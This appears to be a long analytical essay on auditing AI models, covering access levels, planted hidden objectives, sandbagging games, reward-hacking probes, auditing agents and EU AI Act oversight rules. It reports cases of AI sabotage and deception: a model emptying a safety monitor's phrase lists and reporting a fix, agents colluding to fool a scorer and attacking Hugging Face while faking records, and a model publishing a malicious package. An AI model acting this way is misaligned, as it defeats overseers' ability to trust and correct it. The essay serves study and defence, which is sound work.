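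*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) explains how Marks's group planted such an objective, and repeats the work on a model with public weights. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations and for numbers with needless decimal places. They then trained it to act on most of these biases and to conceal this. In the replication, they left five biases out of this second stage, and the model exploited those too, although it had only read about them. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than just a list of habits.

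The four teams in the original game had a few days to find the model's objective, which they hadn't been told. The three teams with the weights and the training data all found it. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The successful teams read the model's activations with sparse autoencoders, tried to provoke revealing behaviour from it, and searched the training data.

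Every team had either both the weights and the training data or neither, so the game can't show how much each one helped. Anthropic later had AI agents replay the game many times with different tools, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. But the data were unusually helpful in this game because they contained documents describing the biases that the model exploited. An auditor is unlikely to find an ordinary model's faults described in its training data.

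The objective was also less hidden from outsiders than the fourth team's failure implies. Marks's group had the model continue an unfinished passage about an assistant that behaved strangely, and 11.4% of the continuations revealed something about the biases. At that rate, a tester who made 25 attempts would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such continuation, though she would still have to recognise its importance.

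The same technique almost never worked on the replica. There, Sheshadri and colleagues found a sparse-autoencoder feature that became active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the invented documents. This is limited evidence that white-box access helps, because the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

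### The case for deeper access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) give the fullest argument that auditors need more than a model's outputs in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They count permission to train the model further as part of white-box access, and describe two other kinds of access. Grey-box access gives an auditor limited internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Outside-the-box access covers materials such as the developer's training data, documentation and internal test results.

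They argue first that there are far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Testers have to guess which inputs matter, so they easily miss rare failures and can't show that a model has no failures. An auditor with access to the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and use this to search for failures directly. She can also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities that the developer thought it had removed come back. She could learn from the developer's records where it took shortcuts and which tests it has already run.

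Casper and colleagues also expect interpretability to provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Black-box tests can only accumulate examples in which it doesn't. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have much stronger evidence that the model treats them alike. The reasoning is sound, but few models would pass. When a user mentions her politics, a good language model will almost certainly represent them, because it needs to follow the conversation. The auditor would then still have to test whether that representation affects the answers.

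Developers worry that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work through an interface that runs their analyses without releasing the weights, or on the developer's premises. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and financial auditors handle confidential records under legal duties.

The opposing view accepts that auditors sometimes need more than black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that such access is the minimum for a useful audit. It works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice, though this last advantage is weaker now that models can often recognise tests. The paper also discusses when auditors need more, which is a more useful question than whether they always do. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes one such case, a model that somebody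 has deliberately trained to secretly serve someone or to misbehave when it meets a secret trigger. It considers black-box tests alone insufficient for national security in this case, and recommends combining white-box tests with audits of the training data.

### Experiments that vary the access

Since 2025, several groups have planted secrets or faults in models and compared what auditors find with different tools. In most of these experiments the auditor is a language model, because it can repeat the same audit hundreds of times without remembering the answer.

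Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. For example, one model gave advice suited to a woman but said it did not know the user's gender. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour per investigation.

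Three papers from the autumn of 2026 cover other kinds of fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, age and other traits. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looked for tasks for which someone had corrupted a model's training data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) varied those three resources together, including in an audit for deception.

| Experiment | Without internals | With internals |
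|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and colleagues: secret facts | The best methods in every setting | Helped consistently, but less |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: 14 hidden behaviours | 35.5% success with ordinary conversation, 58.0% with the best tool | Some gains on the easiest models; 22.3% success with the worst tool |
| *How to train your model organism*: planted biases | The comparison for the other column | All three tools helped with race; one reduced success with age |
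| *Localize-and-Detect*: corrupted tasks | Found more of the corrupted tasks than two signals from the internals | No improvement at either stage of the audit |
| *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*: deception | More data and computing power could replace deeper access for some audits | No apparent help on cases unlike the probes' training examples |

These results count against the simple claim that an auditor will find more if they can see a model's internals. The best black-box tools were often simple. Cywiński and colleagues got good results by writing the beginning of a model's reply, such as "My secret is", and letting the model finish it. In *AuditBench*, the most successful tool had another language model write many different text openings, then showed the agent how the target continued them.

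Extra information can also hinder an audit. One *AuditBench* tool altered a model's activations to make it more honest, but the altered model often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In the deception audit, probes with access to the activations may have become too specialised to the kind of deception in their training examples.

The word "black-box" also means different things in different experiments. *Localize-and-Detect* uses it for a method that relies on next-word probabilities from both the suspect model and the original model it was made from. Casper and colleagues would call that grey-box access, and many outside auditors don't have it. Ordinary customers usually can't write the beginning of a leading model's reply either. So an auditor can more easily do without the weights if the developer gives her unusual freedom in how she questions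 the model.

*AuditBench* is a limited basis for generalising. It measures how well a small AI agent uses each tool, and the agent often misread what it saw. When the agent investigated a model that cheated on programming problems, a sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A human specialist might have understood the clue. In another case, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, up from 1, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

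Some of the models may not have the faults planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models and found that only seven clearly showed the intended behaviour. The screened models appear to be the smaller versions, based on Qwen3-14B, rather than the larger ones used for the main results. Still, an auditor's failure to find a fault means little if the model rarely shows it.

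Black-box methods may also have had an advantage that is now shrinking. In *How to train your model organism*, auditors without access to internals did much better on models that put their bias into words (correlation 0.79). If newer models write out less of their reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute has found, these auditors will have less evidence to work with. None of these experiments tested whether tools that read activations would then do better relative to black-box methods.

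#### Training a model instead of reading it

White-box access seems to have helped most in an experiment where auditors used it to train the models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that hide their abilities by deliberately doing badly in tests. One team prepared five models, two of which did this, and another team at the UK AI Security Institute tried to identify which ones.

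The investigators first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two that were sandbagging and wrongly flagging all three that weren't. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average. Probes correctly indicated sandbagging in one model but also gave false alarms, and the investigators found it hard to know when to trust them.

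They then had up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task did bring out the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so it couldn't reliably show which ones had been sandbagging.

For many purposes that distinction doesn't matter. A regulator who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon needs to know the most it can do, whether or not it was holding back. An auditor can find this out by training the model, without being able to interpret its activations. The experiment used only ten models, including five from a practice game, and one team of investigators, so we can't tell from it how often this would work. Models that hide their abilities without being trained to might also respond differently.

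Someone also has to turn internal evidence into a verdict. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) distinguishes access from usable evidence, and tests whether audit reports rely on internal evidence that belongs to the wrong case. A reader who can't interpret activations may be unable to notice this mistake.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

Planted faults have known answers, but specialists are most useful if they can explain misbehaviour that nobody planned. Anthropic had a chance to try this in 2026, after its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models' task was to find hidden text on a fictional company's computers. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access.

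In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all of them probably security companies' scanners. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to get into a live database. In its written reasoning, the model kept calling the internet a simulation.

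Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) treated the incidents mainly as operational failures in which Claude seemed to have believed that its targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in a longer assessment in September. It admitted that it should not have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed, and it now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

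Most of the evidence for the new explanation didn't come from the model's internals. Investigators took the results Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. The investigators also edited the transcript and reran the model from the edited point. Just before it committed to the malicious package, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route.

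An outsider could do all of this without the weights if the developer supplied the transcripts and let her run the same model from any point in them. That is a lot for a company to concede, but using this access doesn't require expertise in neural networks.

The internal evidence was more tentative. Anthropic's specialists used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into English text, on the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the text indicated that the environment was real, although the model had not written this nearby. Using a second tool, they found that representations of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions when the model described the environment as simulated, slightly more than the usual 8.2%.

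Anthropic rightly calls these findings inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements didn't reflect its internal state. The 19% would be stronger evidence if it came with the corresponding figure for exercises that really were simulated, since the autoencoder sometimes produces false descriptions. The specialists did make a comparison in a similar analysis of another model. They found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack a real target but then carried on, and no reliable sign in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. Even there, a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may just describe what the model was openly writing.

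Evidence from a model's internals could still matter for monitoring. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Reading the model's activations doesn't depend on its written reasoning in the same way. But Anthropic also reports that other safeguards, which it ships with its released models, would have blocked the three main incidents.

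The incidents also show the limits of having specialists. Anthropic has one of the strongest interpretability teams, with complete access to its models, but its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pressed for evidence other than transcripts and objected that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic later found an incident from January that it had missed for longer. It has since given the evaluator METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

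### What a model registers without saying

Developers also look inside models before release and report some of the results in system cards, the documents published with new models. In work reported in Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, specialists identified internal representations associated with fake or suspicious situations and suppressed them during safety tests. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests, so its good conduct had depended partly on treating the situation as a test.

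Testers who couldn't see the model's internals already suspected that it recognised tests, because it often remarked that somebody seemed to be testing it. Its remarks didn't show how much this affected its behaviour, or whether it also recognised tests without saying so. Specialists addressed the first question by intervening on the model's activations to suppress its representations of being tested. They may have missed some, so the true effect may have been larger.

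### Goodfire's probes for cheating

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without really doing it, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) reports that three leading models with public weights did this in 50–96% of runs on three common tests of AI agents. These rates are high, but the definition is broad and includes copying a solution from memory and reasoning about hidden tests, as well as stealing answers outright.

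Goodfire's researchers calculated the average difference in a model's activations between simple examples of cheating code and honest code. This gave them a direction, and they checked what it represented by finding ordinary internet text that activated it strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another described a program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Probes for this direction caught some reward hacking that was missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning, and they worked well beyond the examples they had learned from.

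The UK AI Security Institute's tests had already shown that models cheat, without examining their internals. The probes add a way to watch every run as it happens, using little compute, so that a developer can stop the run or repair a test that rewards cheating. The claim that models "know" they are cheating goes further than the evidence. A model could represent the idea of gaming a test because its task offers many opportunities to do so, without knowing that it is cheating. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits if developers come to rely on probes.

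### Tracing a fault to the training data

Another Goodfire study shows what specialists can learn from training data when the developer is fully open. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its Olmo models' weights, training data, intermediate versions and training instructions. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire used this material to investigate why a late stage of training had made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests.

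That stage used pairs of replies, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Ordinary tests of whether the model refused harmful requests had already revealed the problem, but outside testing couldn't have identified the examples responsible. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred reply complied with a harmful request and the rejected reply discouraged it. The researchers could then change those examples and measure whether the model improved without losing its other gains.

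The method also found something that no tester would have thought to look for. The data included fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, and training had made Olmo more willing to write such stories. This change is harmless, but ordinary tests could also miss a more serious one if nobody had thought to check for it.

The Olmo study supports Casper and colleagues' case for outside-the-box access more than their case for reading activations. The study required people who understand training and a developer willing to show them everything. Ai2 is unusual in publishing its data for anyone to study, whereas an auditor of a leading commercial model would normally have to ask for access.

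### When most alarms are false

Even a good probe produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare enough. If a share *p* of an AI agent's actions is bad, the probe catches a share *c* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of alarms that are real is

(*c* × *p*) / (*c* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

A probe that catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest can therefore be excellent for one purpose and nearly useless for another:

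| Bad actions among a million | Bad actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

The bottom row resembles the lower end of Goodfire's range for reward hacking, where false alarms would hardly matter. Attempts to sabotage a company's computers should be much rarer, so a probe for sabotage would need to be far more precise. If only 100 actions in a million were sabotage, the probe could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless action in 11,000 for half its alarms to be real.

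Someone has to check which alarms are real. At five minutes each, the 10,089 alarms in the top row would take one person about 21 working weeks. The reviewer would also see more than 100 false alarms for each real one, and people tend to stop looking carefully when doing this kind of work.

A second check can filter out many of the false alarms. If it confirmed 90% of the real alarms and dismissed 95% of the false ones, 81 real alarms and about 500 false ones would remain, raising the share of real ones to 14%. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Two probes that both react to any mention of hacking would mostly flag the same harmless conversations, so it makes more sense to follow a probe with a review of what the agent did.

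Anthropic faced the problem on a much larger scale when it searched for further cybersecurity incidents. Its first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Anthropic gave Claude the job of reading the flagged transcripts. At five minutes per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 380 years. The full search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

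## Can AI systems do the specialists' work?

Anthropic had Claude read those 9.2 million transcripts because no team of people could have done it in time. AI agents can also do other parts of a specialist's job, such as questioning a model, running interpretability tools on it and writing up the results. If they did this well, a few specialists could examine far more models than they can now. But whoever received the agents' reports would need a way to check them.

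### How an auditing agent works

An auditing agent is a language model with a goal, a set of tools and somewhere to keep notes. In *AuditBench*, the collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent a research log and a list of suspected behaviours. The agent questions the model being audited, records what it notices, adds a suspicion to the list and picks a tool to test it. After a set number of turns, it must cut the list to at most ten suspicions. Another language model then judges whether any of them matches the planted behaviour.

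One of these models gave glowing feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally, so ordinary questions did not reveal this behavior. The agent used a tool that prompted the model to write messages its users might send, and in some of them the user claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent sent such messages back to the model, got gushing replies, and worked out the pattern.

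Other agents search widely instead of pursuing one suspicion. Anthropic's open-source tool *Petri* takes short instructions that each describe a situation, simulates it, adjusts to what the model does, and picks out the most interesting transcripts. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's version of Petri could recognise models trained to sabotage the company. In 2025, Anthropic had reported on three auditing agents, one of which replayed the hidden-objective game that human teams had played.

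| Auditing agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator (2025) | Find the hidden objective from the human teams' game | 13% of attempts, or 42% when many agents pooled their findings |
| Test builder (2025) | Write a test that separates models with a given behaviour from models without it | 88% of attempts |
| Wide search (2025) | Find ten planted behaviours | Seven, with a person reviewing the transcripts |
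| *AuditBench* agent (2026) | Name a planted behaviour in up to ten guesses | Over 50% with the best tools |
| Petri (2026) | Pick out three saboteurs among five models | One alone, all three with a person's help |

Some of these figures overstate how well the agents would do in practice. Anthropic developed its investigator on the same game it used for the test, and an *AuditBench* agent succeeds if one guess in ten is right, whereas a regulator with ten suspicions would still have to find out which was true. Newer models would probably do better than the old ones these agents ran on, but the models to be audited have also improved.

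The investigator often fixed on an early hypothesis and stopped considering others, which is why pooling the work of many agents helped so much. It also lost track of its findings during long investigations, which a person usually wouldn't do. The *AuditBench* agent made poor use of some good tools. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool without the agent to check whether its output contained the answer, and some tools that did well on this check hardly helped the agent. It might try a good tool five or ten times and then go back to ordinary conversation. Sometimes it saw the planted behaviour but dismissed it as an unimportant quirk.

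#### Evidence that got lost in the summary

Treutlein and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but did not train them to hide it. In one transcript, an engineer asked one of these models to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious phrases, which left the monitor unable to detect deception, and reported that it had fixed the problem.

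Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for each audit. It nearly always flagged the sabotage when it scored a single transcript, but for two of the three sabotaging models, its overall report didn't mention sabotage and the average scores looked normal. The clear cases were lost among many examples of milder misbehaviour. A researcher who normally does this job at Anthropic then had two hours to review the results. He read the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly.

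The two harmless models in this test were unusually erratic, and Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded alone if it had compared the saboteurs with an ordinary Claude model. A saboteur that tried to hide would have been harder for both the agent and the researcher to identify. Still, the researcher helped in this test by knowing which transcripts mattered, without needing to read any activations.

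### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, but in perhaps 30–40% of the tasks the flaw couldn't be exploited. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some discovered they could leave messages for one another in the system they used to install software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about how to fool the scoring program. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

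Two people from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behaviour of AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore "heavily delegated" the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and produced well over a thousand pages. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the model, worth about $400,000.

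#### What the investigators could check

The investigators tested some of the work against facts they could establish separately. To find out whether they had all the relevant transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and had an agent look for the transcript in which each was written. The first set had about 285 transcripts, and the agent could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to their authors. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six. The agent had therefore missed some, but it was right that most of the activity was missing from the set. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, in which the agent traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that sent them and six more to a likely author.

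The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the agents helped write a program to estimate them. The investigators tested it by hiding each of about 139,000 known times in turn and comparing it with the program's estimate. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The investigators also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions.

The investigators found other mistakes late or by luck. An agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for deception missed that some of the attackers had learned to fake records of their own actions. After the investigators noticed this, a search for such tampering found at least 96 transcripts with it but still missed cases they knew about. They had little time to read the results of three of their twelve searches.

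#### What they could not check

The investigators couldn't rule out that their own agents had lied to them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators saw no specific sign of lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal research prototype. The investigators couldn't question it because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

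METR thinks that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. The investigators tested the records behind their findings on the message board's size and the order of events in several ways. Their account of the attackers' motives is less reliable because it depends much more on passages that the agents chose and summarised, which METR warns may be too charitable.

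### Who checks the interpreter?

Suppose a regulator can't read a model's activations and asks an AI system to interpret them for her. She has to know whether that system is reliable. If she asks a second AI system to check the first, she has to know whether the second is reliable, and so on. This problem already arises with natural language autoencoders, which use a modified copy of a model to describe the model's activations.

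Other instruments have the same problem, and people solve it by testing them on something they already know. For example, a thermometer should read 0°C in melting ice, and people can see that the ice is melting without using another thermometer. The nearest equivalent for an auditing agent is a test on a model in which the testers have planted a fault.

Like a human specialist, the agent may do worse on real faults than on planted ones. If it recognises that it is being tested, it might also try harder, or behave more honestly, than it would in a real audit. Researchers can plant only faults they know how to create. They can't yet make a model whose sincerity they know for certain, so they can't check judgments of sincerity against a known answer.

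A person can also read part of the material directly. Anthropic's researcher read the transcripts that Petri had scored highest, and METR's investigators read mostly what their agents had flagged, plus some random passages. Reading what an agent flagged reveals its false alarms, but finding what it missed requires reading a random sample of what it dismissed. By the rule of three, if a sample of 300 has no faults, up to 1% of the rest could still have them. That would be at most about a dozen of METR's 1,300 transcripts, but it could be almost five million of the 481 million that Anthropic searched.

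### When two checkers miss the same faults

A regulator might hope that a second agent will catch what the first one misses. If each misses 10% of faults, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they fail on exactly the same faults, together they still miss 10%, and the second agent has added nothing. In general, when each agent misses a share *m* of the faults, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

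*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

| Correlation between the agents' misses | Share of faults both miss | Out of 1,000 faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 (the same faults) | 10% | 100 |

Even a weak correlation between the agents' misses nearly triples the number of faults that get through. Adding agents has limited benefit, because if every available model overlooks the same 5% of faults, a hundred agents will overlook them too.

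Language models may share blind spots, partly because their developers train them on much of the same text, and sometimes on one another's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. These were exam-style questions, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to audits.

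METR's investigation contains an example from real work. One of the attackers used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The agent that summarised this episode didn't make clear that the attacker's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first summary had perhaps *overstated* the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the message board. METR found no evidence that either agent was deliberately playing the incident down, but anyone who treated the second opinion as independent confirmation would have been misled.

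A short program that lists every outside address an agent contacted would be a better second checker here, because the agent's reasons can't influence its output. A regulator can also measure how often both checkers miss the same faults by testing them on the same set of planted faults. If each misses 100 out of 1,000 and their errors are independent, they should have about ten misses in common. If they have 60 in common, the regulator should look for a different kind of second checker.

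### When checking is easier than finding

The best reply to the regress is that a person can often check an answer without being able to find it. Finding two numbers that multiply to make 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 does. If an auditing agent's findings were this easy to check, nobody would need to know whether the agent was reliable.

Some findings from AI auditing agents are easy to check. If Petri flags a transcript in which a model disables a safety monitor, a person can read it and confirm what happened, even if Petri has made many mistakes elsewhere. But when an agent reports finding no problems, there is no such transcript to read. This makes it hard to check that a model has no serious fault, which is mostly what regulators want to know.

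#### Machine-checked proof

Mathematicians can check even a claim that something never happens with a formal proof, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A computer program called a proof checker can confirm each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs an ideal task for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. People need to trust only the checker, which is a small program.

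In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced a proof for which Claude wrote 13 million lines and established 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. The theorem already had a 129-page proof, which experts took months to verify. Two separately written checkers accepted the new proof, so a mathematician has to confirm that the final statement is Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody has to read the 13 million lines.

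The method also works on ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 widely used software libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). They cover 239 test programs and show that each will finish without crashing or misusing memory on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Testing could not show this, because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of just 100 bytes.

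The guarantee applies only to a modelled computer with a particular type of processor and operating system, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) points out. It also doesn't cover whether a library gives the right answer, since a program that ignored its input and stopped at once would never crash. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but Keles (2026), who is very optimistic about the method, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verified systems can still have bugs and that people mean different things by "verified".

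#### Why nobody can yet prove that a model is honest

To prove that a model is honest, someone would first have to define honesty mathematically. One possible definition is that, for every input, the model represents as true whatever its reply asserts. Inputs are easy to specify because they are strings of tokens. But nobody has an exact definition of when a string of tokens asserts something, given that models also write fiction, play roles and mislead by leaving things out. Nobody knows how to tell from a model's weights and activations what it represents as true, either.

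Requiring every assertion to *be* true wouldn't solve the problem, because an honest model can be mistaken, and the proof would need a formal description of the world to check the assertions against.

A developer could replace the undefined terms with something measurable, such as the score from a probe trained to detect lies. The statement would then be precise, and an AI system might one day be able to prove it, but it would only be about the probe's score. If the probe failed on sentences containing "not", as some such probes did, the model could still lie even though the proof was valid. The proof would also be hard to produce, since researchers have mostly proved much simpler properties of much smaller networks, such as that slightly altering an image won't change how a network classifies it.

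Proof could help sooner with the ordinary software around a model. Engineers can state exactly a property such as "nothing one agent does can change what another agent reads." If someone had tried to prove this about OpenAI's test system, the proof should have failed at the shared software store where the agents left their messages, provided the engineers' description of the system included the store.

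### What people can hand over

Specialists can safely delegate work to AI systems when the results are easy to check or omissions do little harm. An agent can try thousands of prompts, suggest labels for a sparse autoencoder's features, search transcripts for leads or write a proof. If it overlooks one lead out of twenty, the auditors still have more leads than if nobody had searched.

People still have to decide what counts as a fault. The agent that excused the stolen credentials had found the relevant facts, but it treated the approval of other misbehaving agents as a justification. More computing power wouldn't have corrected that, but a clear rule from the investigators might have. For the same reason, a person who understands both the system and the harm a proof is meant to rule out needs to read the wording of the property being proved.

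They also have to measure how much the agents miss, which requires some knowledge of internals when the agents use interpretability tools. Only someone who knows that a probe can learn to detect rudeness instead of crime will think of testing it on polite criminals. A few such people could design the tests for many agents.

Developing new methods is harder to classify. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as writing that auditing "is starting to get really hard" and needs new techniques. AI systems may well invent some of them. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how Claude, working autonomously, trained models to do better on public tests for common faults, but it calls measuring the success of such research "enormously challenging". If one AI system trains a model until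 another stops finding faults in it, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to pass the second system's checks. People can get some evidence of which happened by running tests that neither system has seen.

The researcher who rescued the saboteur audit in two hours had done the same job on earlier models. A successor who had read only agents' summaries might not have known where to look. Leaving the routine reading to agents could therefore cause the same loss of skill that Bainbridge feared in plant operators.

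## What does the law require overseers to understand?

An organisation could guard against this loss of skill by having some people regularly practise examining models directly. The main AI laws in the European Union and the United States don't clearly require this. They mostly require overseers to know what a system can do and where it fails. A few give regulators or auditors access that might extend to a model's weights and activations, but none requires anyone to examine them.

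### Overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies many of its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it. A welfare agency that buys a program for assessing claims is a deployer.

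Article 14 covers human oversight, but the duty falls on the provider, which has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, the provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
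- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Understanding a system's capacities and limitations means knowing how it behaves. A caseworker could meet this standard by learning that a model tends to leave older entries out of its summaries of long files, without knowing why. Article 14 comes closer to the internals when it mentions interpretation tools, since such a tool might show which facts contributed most to a score. But it mentions these tools only as an example and doesn't require the provider to invent better ones.

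The duty concerning automation bias is unusual because it requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of one of their own weaknesses. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, the deployer sets the caseload. The analysis also suggests that a duty about awareness may be hard to enforce. An employer could show staff a slide about automation bias once a year and claim they were aware of it.

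When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this extra rule for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. The rule doesn't require either person to know more about the system.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Act doesn't define "competence" here. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, so much of what an overseer knows will come from the provider. If the provider leaves a danger out of the instructions, as Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, even a competent, well-trained overseer may never learn of it.

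Inspectors will have trouble deciding whether a deployer's oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that traditional compliance tests can't easily measure this. The most direct test would be to count how many planted errors the overseers catch. Article 14 doesn't mention such a test, but it requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, which would give a regulator a reasonable basis for demanding one. The 2025 paper also notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific rules.

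### When EU regulators can look inside

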